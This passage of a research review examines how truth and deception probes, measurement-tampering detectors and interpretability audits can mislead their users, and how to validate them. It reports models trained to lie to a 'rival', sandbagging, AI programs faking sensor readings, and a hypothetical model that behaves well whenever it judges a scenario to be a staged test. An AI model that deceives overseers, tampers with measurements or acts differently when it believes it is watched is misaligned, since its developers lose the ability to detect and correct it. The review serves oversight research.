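### Searching for truth by its consistency

If human labels can't separate truth from human belief, one option is to use no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question qᵢ into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (xᵢ⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (xᵢ⁻), and records the model's activations on both. It then rescales the activations on the "Yes" texts and on the "No" texts separately so that each group has the same average, which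 makes it harder for a probe to learn merely which word came last. Finally, it trains a linear probe p to minimise

Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }.

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would be this consistent.

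Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question passes the test. Let h(q) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and the second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, so the total is the lowest possible. The property could be "the true answer is yes", "a capable person would answer yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Passing the test therefore gives an overseer no reason to think that a feature represents the true answer rather than the answer a capable person would give.

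The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared CCS with two standard ways of finding structure without labels, principal component analysis and clustering, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, all three methods dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

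They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her verdict, chosen at random, on the review. All three methods now predicted Alice's verdict regardless of the review. Some probes followed her opinion even when the text didn't state it. In a topic-classification task, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers for new texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers.

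Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer and CCS had selected something else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to a hidden assumption in CCS that, once rescaling has removed the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

The claim that the probes learned Alice's opinion is also a guess. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same answers if it only checked whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the last word of the prompt.

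A stricter consistency test might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any such test would exclude other people's beliefs. A coherent person's beliefs are also consistent, and representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough of these features for someone to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many. A short list would help, but someone would still have to recognise which feature on it represented the truth.

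### Probes trained on easy questions

Mallen and colleagues kept the labels but restricted them to questions that people could plausibly answer. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 data sets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

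The experimenters trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. In the most demanding version, a probe learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its score was

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the average AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, 0.87, and the floor is the average for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53.

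| Probe | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 75% |
| Difference between average activations, paired texts | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap when it didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. CCS did much worse when it could use all the data, although its supposed advantage is that it doesn't need labels. The additional prompts probably made some other difference more prominent than truth. CCS was also sensitive to style: on Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

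The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing on familiar questions reached 95% of its maximum. This rule selects between the two concepts without labels for cases where they differ. It depends on the model computing the correct answer before it computes its output.

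They also tried a simple form of ARC's idea of flagging outputs that come from an unusual mechanism. They collected the probe outputs from all layers on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to them, and measured how far a new prompt x lay from it:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The best versions of the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The name "Bob" alone is unlikely to explain this result, because the detector did worst on three data sets where the fine-tuning had barely changed the models' answers.

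These results are encouraging for two concepts that are more alike than gender and profession. But Bob's mistakes follow crude rules, unlike a capable person's. The quirky models had also learned to answer Alice's hard questions correctly, so they needed to represent the truth on hard questions. A classifier trained only to match human judgement may never compute anything more accurate than that judgement.

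### Labels with two meanings

More recent experiments show how easily a truth probe can learn the other concept. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same, so a "truth probe" trained there is equally a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, which means that for any such probe

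AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for this behaviour until it deceived the rival on every trial tested. A last-layer probe trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, because it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. Someone who took it for a truth probe could have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth, but a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

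Probes trained on ambiguous labels did not always learn the prescribed answer. For two models that gave the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. High accuracy on held-out ally trials also didn't show which concept a probe had learned. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

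Jayabahu's remedy needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught deceiving. The mixed probe was also trained on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probe, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, but none of the models deceived reliably on that task. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the bit. Pushing the activations of the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

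In the models whose results Jayabahu plots layer by layer, even the probes that ended up reversed scored 1.000 at earlier layers. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that truth is easier to recover before the last layers. But choosing the earliest informative layer isn't always safe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without negation. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated versions, and they recovered only in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues' rule would probably have picked one of the bad layers, because the statements it uses to choose a layer include no negations.

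Experimenters can resolve the ambiguity if they know which signal to vary. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes for deception in Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean test data but were fragile when the data changed. Training them on text in several styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. A developer can rewrite an honest sentence in another style and know that it is still honest. But she can't separate the truth from what a capable person believes in the same way, because she would need statements that such a person gets wrong and someone who knows that they are wrong.

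### Choosing directions by their descriptions

The experiment closest to SHIFT's naming step is in Yoo and Skapars (2026), *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They wanted a deception probe trained on role-playing scenarios to work on other kinds of deception. They took the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations varied most on the training data. For each direction, a language model read the eight examples at each end, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. No direction scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs and trained a new probe on only those.

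| Directions available to the probe | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary probe) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing directions by description closed 78% of the gap on one data set and 25% on another. On a third, the ordinary probe already did so well that the comparison was uninformative. The 19 directions with the most variance did much worse than the chosen ones on both data sets in the table, so using fewer directions doesn't explain the improvement.

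Descriptions can therefore help with a concept like deception, even when they are based only on examples from the original setting. But the signals the judge had to exclude were mostly surface features of the role-playing scripts, which are easier to recognise than a rival notion of truth. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the directions to check that their descriptions were accurate, and they tested only one model and one source of training data.

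### Events and the sensors that report them

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a benchmark for the pair Marks was more hopeful about. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four data sets with several measurements of an event.

| Data set | Event | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | a diamond is still in the vault after a short program has run | the vault's greatest shine and hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" |
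| Generated stories | an AI in a story reaches its profit target | what an auditor would find in three checks |
| Text properties | a text meets a stated condition | whether an edited version contains three kinds of content |
| Function correctness | a piece of code does what its description asks | the results of test cases |

In the vault, for example, a program can replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness and overwrite the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements are then positive. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements are positive and the event happened.

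A *trusted* set contains only cases where the measurements are right, while a broader *untrusted* set includes unlabeled fake positives. The diamond data have 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. The benchmark is an instance of the relaxed version of Marks's problem because a method may use the untrusted inputs without their true labels. The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones, and the ceiling is the score of a model or probe trained with the true labels.

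Most of the methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. The baselines use its predictions directly or train a model on the trusted set alone. The others try to exploit the structure of tampering:

- A probe for evidence of tampering learns to separate untrusted cases where the measurements disagree from trusted cases. A clumsy attempt may fool one sensor and miss another, and the probe may then recognise attempts that fooled them all.
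- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes what the model knows about the measurements and then trains a probe on the trusted set. If n is the direction (of length 1) from the average activations of cases with a negative measurement to those with all measurements positive, it replaces activations z with z − (z · n)n.
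- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves some untrusted cases out when training the overall prediction, so that the model has less reason to base it on signs of tampering.

On the diamond data, four methods beat the baselines. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some methods trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5. These had generalised in the wrong direction, as Jayabahu's ally-trained probe did. The tampering probe also beat the baselines on text properties but did not come close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues say in their discussion that the methods almost match the ceiling on the first two data sets, but they say in their results section that none comes close, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

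Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than other kinds of hidden knowledge because failed attempts leave evidence. The methods did worse on the text and function data sets, which lack strong evidence of this kind. This fits the explanation, but other differences between the data sets may also have contributed. On function correctness, the model predicted the tests poorly, and even training on the true labels gave low scores. The model also may not need to work out whether the code is right in order to predict the tests. For example, a function that should add x and y but returns 2x passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A model that predicts both results by working through the two sums may have no representation of correctness for a probe to find.

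*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up from the same group, argues that the problem is promising because of its extra structure. General attempts to extend a model's behaviour from easy cases to hard ones had not found a technique that reliably helps. One critic replied that nobody can build several robust measurements for most important tasks.

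Marks wanted researchers to set the best result on this benchmark by interpreting models, but no such result appears to have been published. Roger and colleagues' probes use activations, but nobody names the features or checks whether a classifier depends on the sensors. That check would be harder on the diamond data than in Marks's camera example. A program can overwrite both the functions that remove objects from the vault and those that report on it. A good classifier must take account of the removal functions, since they affect where the diamond ends up. Reliance on a feature for "overwritten function" would therefore be acceptable, while reliance on a feature for the printed output would be suspicious. A person checking the classifier would need a dictionary that separates the two features.

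### What makes a pair separable

A model's internals can help choose between two concepts only if the model represents them separately. The labelled probes found the truth in Farquhar's prompts, in the quirky models and in Jayabahu's deceivers, so a model can retain the truth even when it outputs or emphasises something else. For truth and human belief, the most relevant evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applied truth probes to falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. A probe that separated these falsehoods from "era-false" statements was almost at right angles to the truth probe. The paper warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and models have been trained on text that describes these beliefs as wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable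 models. It acknowledges that its probes may not measure truth, since pretraining largely consists of imitating what people write.

Separate representations were not enough for CCS, because nothing in the method identifies the intended one. The unintended concept is easier to rule out if it involves something that the intended one doesn't need. For example, gender is associated with pronouns, and tampering is associated with failed attempts and attention to sensors. If a model predicts human belief by first working out the truth and then adjusting for what people get wrong, features for that adjustment might reveal that it is predicting belief. But if the model evaluates the evidence as a capable person would, it may use the same steps to predict truth and belief, and there would be no extra feature to find.

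The person must also be able to check the name she gives to a feature. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word with SAEs and the logit lens. Behavioural methods worked too. Anyone can check a proposed word against the hints, but a feature for truth has no equally simple check because of the regress objection. Old errors partly help, because a person can distinguish what people believed then from what is known now. A feature that doesn't track those errors is a better candidate for truth than one that does, but it could still represent what capable people believe today.

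## What would validate a choice made from internals

Suppose an inspector examines a classifier's internals and reports that it uses the intended signal. A developer's trust in that report should depend on how often the inspector's method passes classifiers that use the unintended signal and how often it flags classifiers that do not.

Suppose a method flags 90% of the classifiers that use the unintended signal and 30% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 classifiers, where "bad" means that a classifier uses the unintended signal.

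| Bad classifiers in 1,000 | Flagged (bad / good) | Chance that a flagged classifier is bad | Passed (bad / good) | Chance that a passed classifier is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 / 270 | 25% | 10 / 630 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 450 / 150 | 75% | 50 / 350 | 12.5% |
| 900 | 810 / 30 | 96% | 90 / 70 | 56% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a classifier is bad by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a pass divides them by seven. If half of the candidates are bad, a classifier that passes is probably good, but if nine in ten are bad, it is still more likely to be bad than good. A share that high is plausible. When two signals both predict every label, training may nearly always produce the rule that is easier to learn, and both of the biography classifiers that Marks and colleagues edited had learned to sort people mainly by gender.

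The developer can't work out either error rate from the one classifier she is inspecting. She needs to test the method on classifiers she already knows to be good or bad, including some of each. Testing only bad ones would give the 90% but could not distinguish this method from one that flags everything. She also needs enough good ones, because if the 30% comes from flagging 3 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If half the candidates are bad, the chance that a flagged classifier is bad could then be anywhere from 58% to 93%.

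### When the known answer is wrong

Training a model to use a particular signal does not guarantee that it will. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, which tests a way to audit classifiers that detect skin cancer. Their audit uses an image generator with one control for each of seven signs that dermatologists look for. The audit turns up one control, leaves the other six alone, and records how much the classifier's score changes. To test the audit, they trained classifiers to detect a single sign and checked whether the audit could identify it.

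One of these signs was a blue-whitish veil over the lesion. Rahman and colleagues trained the classifier to separate the images with the highest veil labels from those with the lowest. But very few lesions have a veil. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in that label, compared with 1.22 in the label for blood vessels. The audit found that the classifier responded much more to blood vessels than to the veil. This counted as a failure of the audit under the rule that Rahman and colleagues had set beforehand.

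The classifier may have learned to detect blood vessels, in which case the audit was right and the "known" answer was wrong. The generator's veil control was also poor, so the case is ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues then built better test classifiers for four other signs by pairing images that differed strongly in one sign and hardly at all in the remaining six. The audit identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers, while concept activation did so for 11.

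### Checks in order of strength

The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The weaker checks are still necessary when a stronger one is used, because each check rules out a different mistake.

| Check | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate random features as well | any edit of this size would have had the same effect | the name of the feature |
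| Inspect good models in the same way | the finding is just as common in good models | the test models may differ from the one in question |
| Use several judges who don't know the answer | the judge saw what she expected to see | all the judges may make the same mistake |
| Repeat with a second dictionary or method | the finding is peculiar to one tool | both tools may share a false assumption |
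| Write down predictions before testing them | the inspector fitted the explanation to the results | a rival explanation may predict the same results |
| Test on labelled disambiguating data that the inspector hasn't seen | the classifier uses the wrong signal on such inputs | its behaviour on other kinds of input |

How demanding a random control is depends on the features it draws on, which is why SHIFT's control was weak. An inspector who tests many features also needs to correct for the number of tests. If she tests 512 features that have no effect, about 26 will pass at the usual 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes comparing the real features with artificial ones that have the same correlations but no true connection to the outcome.

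Even a test that rejects every artificial feature may accept wrong names for real ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with SAEs for two small language models. It named each feature after the next word that became unusually common when the feature was active, and accepted the name if the word was more than four times as common as usual. None of 16 artificial features passed. The experiment then ablated real features with accepted names and calculated

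S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference,

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction loss at places connected with the named word, and ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere. A name had support if ΔL_C was positive and S was above 1.96. Only 45% of the accepted names had such support, against 0.5% for control features that were about as active. The names therefore carried real information, but an inspector who relied on them would often have been wrong about what a feature does. The share of correct names may be higher than 45%, because an ablation can miss a feature's role if another pathway compensates.

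The inspector can measure her false-alarm rate on good models, but only if she treats them exactly as she treats the suspect. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) requires a negative control to go through the whole analysis, including any selection of results. If she reads 46 features in the suspect and reports the most suspicious one, she must do the same with good models, where some feature will also be the most suspicious. Suppose she can name any of 100 signals and names the right one 90% of the time. Her finding multiplies the odds that the suspect uses the named signal by 90 if she would name that signal in only 1% of good models, but by only 3 if the signal is "gender", her favourite answer, and she gives it for 30% of them.

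Rahman and colleagues show how a single control can mislead. They trained a classifier on shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing about cancer. Its largest response to the audit was only 2.3% of the cancer classifiers' typical response, which looked like a clear pass. But its scores hardly varied, and relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores, the figure was 47%. They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels and found statistically significant responses among these too. The cancer classifiers still responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as this group, so that finding survived. However, a classifier trained on shuffled labels has learned neither signal, so to choose between profession and gender, the developer also needs classifiers known to use profession.

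Agreement between judges can look better than it is. In the Gemma biography experiment, the person rejected 43 of 46 features. Two judges who each rejected 43 at random would agree on about 88% of the features. If two real judges agreed on 90%, Cohen's κ would be only (0.90 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88), or a little under 0.2. Even perfect agreement wouldn't validate the choice if the passages both judges read were ambiguous.

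A second method helps most when it doesn't depend on the same data or assumptions as the first. Concept activation passed the veil test that the audit failed, but Rahman and colleagues explain that concept activation's example images came from the same faulty labels as the test classifier. They had a similar worry about their own 16 successes, since one program had labelled the images for both the generator and the test classifiers. They repeated the test with labels from a second program, and the audit again identified the right sign for all 12 classifiers they could build, which covered three of the four signs. The two programs learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they could still share some errors.

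The measure of agreement must also be sensitive to the claim being tested. Researchers often compare two models using linear CKA, a score for how similar their activations are overall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* points out that this score stays the same when the proposed match between the models is randomly scrambled. A test that a match could pass on either CKA or reconstruction accuracy accepted 12 of 20 false matches between language models. Another test changed one model's activations, used the proposed match to transfer the change to the other model, and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected all the false matches and accepted the four real ones.

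Writing down predictions before a test guards against explanations that can be adjusted to fit any result. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend treating every description of a component as a hypothesis and asking whether it predicts the network's behaviour. Rahman and colleagues put each rule into the program before running the test. One rule required at least 50 pairs of training images for each sign. The fourth sign had only 37, so they counted it as not passed rather than lowering the limit. A useful prediction must also contradict the rival explanation. For example, "the classifier will call male nurses professors" is more useful than "ablating this feature will change some answers", which fits almost any explanation of the feature.

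A developer can test that last prediction directly with labelled examples that separate profession from gender. If a classifier that uses profession is right about 90% of male nurses and one that uses gender is right about 10%, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of profession by nine. Three correct answers multiply them by 729, whereas a pass from the imaginary inspector multiplies them by seven. Real classifiers can fall between these two rates, and more examples are then needed. Before editing, the Gemma classifier was right about roughly 36% of the people in the crossed groups, so a developer would need perhaps a hundred examples to measure its accuracy to within ten points. The inspector must not see these examples, because they are no longer an independent test if she uses them to decide which features to remove.

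A developer with plenty of such data could train on it, so this check is most useful for measuring how reliable a method is on tasks where these labels exist, before anyone uses the method on tasks where they don't.

### Writing an input that separates the rivals

Once inspection has identified a feature that the classifier may be relying on, a developer who lacks disambiguating data can often create some and use it to test the classifier's behaviour. If the suspected feature is gender, she can take a female nurse's biography and change the name, the pronouns and any other signs of gender. The description of the person's work stays the same, so the correct label is still "nurse". If the classifier's prediction changes from "nurse" to "professor", it relies on gender.

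Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of test on language models. When Gemma-3-27B explained a short program, 26 of its 30 answers gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The computation was the same in both versions, so the original names must have been causing the mistake.

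The edit has to change the suspect signal and little else. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once, as well as behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after small changes in wording. The developer can check for such instability by also changing "Sarah" to "Anna". If that flips the answer too, the classifier is sensitive to names in general, and the test provides little evidence that it uses gender. She should also check that she has changed enough. If "née" is still in the text, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the classifier ignores gender.

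Clean edits are much harder to make in images. Turning up the pigmentation control in Rahman and colleagues' generator increased the measured veil more than the measured pigmentation. The generator's early images also had unnatural colours, and until this was corrected, around 80% of them fell outside the range of nearly all real photographs. A classifier might respond to those colours rather than to the edited feature. Pasting a hospital's tag onto an X-ray, as Adebayo and colleagues did, is easier.

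A changed answer is also more informative than an unchanged one. If the classifier still answers "nurse" for every edited biography, gender is probably not the problem, but the classifier could still be relying on another signal that nobody thought to test.

Finding the hypothesis may not require looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool that reads activations had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In every case, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A developer would probably think of gender, too, on learning that every nurse in her data was a woman. Inspection is worth more when the signal is something nobody would think of testing, such as a tag in the corner of some X-rays, but the people and tools in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments did badly with signals of this kind.

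### Whether the evidence must be behavioural

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes the most direct case against relying on internals alone. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the essay considers what evidence of this would persuade people to take strong and expensive action, such as withdrawing the AI from use. In one example, a probe predicts terrible consequences from an action that looks harmless to every human, even after someone has explained the danger. Redwood Research doubts that the people in charge would act on this prediction, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the probe. To convince them, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

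This leaves internals with a supporting role. They could help someone find an input on which the AI does something plainly bad, or show whether a bad action was deliberate. An internal reading might even be enough if it looked malign and predicted what the AI went on to do. The essay warns that someone who searches hard enough for incriminating inputs might be able to make any model look misaligned. This is the false-alarm problem again, and the remedy is to search just as hard on a model known to be good.

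The argument is about persuasion, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is weak. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how much a developer would lose by acting on it. A developer who must pick one of two classifiers with identical outputs loses almost nothing by rejecting the one with the more suspicious features, so odds of 3 to 1 are enough. Those odds would not justify withdrawing a valuable product. The essay allows for less drastic responses, such as extra precautions by employees who do believe the evidence.

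The main reply is that in some cases behaviour cannot settle the choice. A model might behave well until it is certain that it has a real opportunity to do harm, and it might recognise that every opportunity its developers stage is fake. Nobody could then write an input that distinguishes it from a good model. If one model tracks the truth and another tracks what humans believe, it may be easy to find an input on which they disagree, but nobody can say which is right.

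Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why labels are hard to get for deception. An opossum that plays dead and a poker player who bluffs both mislead others, but only the poker player acts because of what someone else will believe. It is hard to tell from a language model's output which of these it resembles. In one experiment, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They think the instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who labelled its answers as lies would be training or testing a lie detector on honest statements. Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher would still have to check whether the model holds it.

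Redwood Research agrees that an AI's actions may become too subtle for people to understand even with help, and that a misaligned AI could then do harm without leaving persuasive evidence. The two sides' remaining disagreement is over whether internal evidence could ever be good enough to act on in that situation.

Marks offers a heuristic for deciding when to use interpretability. The ordinary way to fix a model is to collect inputs, judge its outputs and train it to do better. If developers can easily produce and recognise the bad behaviour, this will probably work better than any method based on internals. Interpretability is worth trying when nobody can judge the outputs or when the necessary inputs are impractical to collect. For example, all the X-rays that show pneumonia might come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier could then learn to recognise the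 hospital instead of the disease, and collecting the missing combinations might mean moving sick patients. Even so, Marks advises developers to try hard to get better data first.

The heuristic is sensible, but it directs inspectors towards cases where the strongest checks are unavailable. Some cases are exceptions because the only obstacle is that nobody has thought of the right signal. For example, once an inspector has identified the hospital's tag, a developer can test for it in minutes. When the obstacle is a missing label, identifying the suspected feature doesn't supply the label, so confidence in the inspector must come from her record on other cases.

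### How far success on solvable cases carries over

That record may not transfer well. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, and then tried to discover the habits from the models' activations. Success depended heavily on the training method, and a method that made one habit easy to find did not reliably do so for another.

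The largest difference came from models that had learned a habit by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. With one tool, an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), an AI investigator identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models but only 16.3% of tests on the imitators. AuditBench shows a similar spread. Sheshadri and colleagues report average success rates across their tools of 51.3% for the easiest type of model to audit and 22.2% for the hardest.

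A drop of this size would ruin the imaginary inspector's method. If it flagged 36% of bad classifiers instead of 90%, and still flagged 30% of good ones, a flag would multiply the odds that a classifier was bad by only 1.2. If half the candidates were bad, a classifier that passed would have a 48% chance of being bad. A developer who relied on the original error rates would put that chance at 12.5%.

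Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models trained in many different ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a test model should remain as capable as the models it stands in for. It also recommends checking whether the test model's activations look natural, which earlier studies have rarely done. These precautions make the error rates more realistic, but they can't show that the rates apply to a model that learned its unintended signal without anyone planting it.

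That step may be large, because the tools that did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test had helped earlier investigators find planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as an active concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt. The tools' reports nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's reports explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

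They still defend using solvable cases. A test can have a reliable answer only if someone can settle its questions another way, so doing well on it is never useful in itself. But the result can raise or lower confidence in a tool when it is used on questions without such an answer. Failure is probably a better guide to how the tool will do on those questions than success is. A tool that can't identify the cause of a mistake when an edited prompt would reveal it is unlikely to do better when the cause is harder to isolate. But a tool that succeeds may have relied on something that the harder case lacks.

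Smith and colleagues make a related point about deception detectors. They argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple lies works on strategic ones, and that people will want such a test before they pause a deployment because of what the detector finds. They don't claim that the detector will fail.

Solvable tests would be more informative if they were hard for the same reason as the unsolvable case. A perfect record on pairs like gender and profession is little evidence that an inspector can distinguish truth from human belief. A closer test would use two concepts whose features look alike to her, and would withhold the examples that separate them, along with their labels, until she has chosen.
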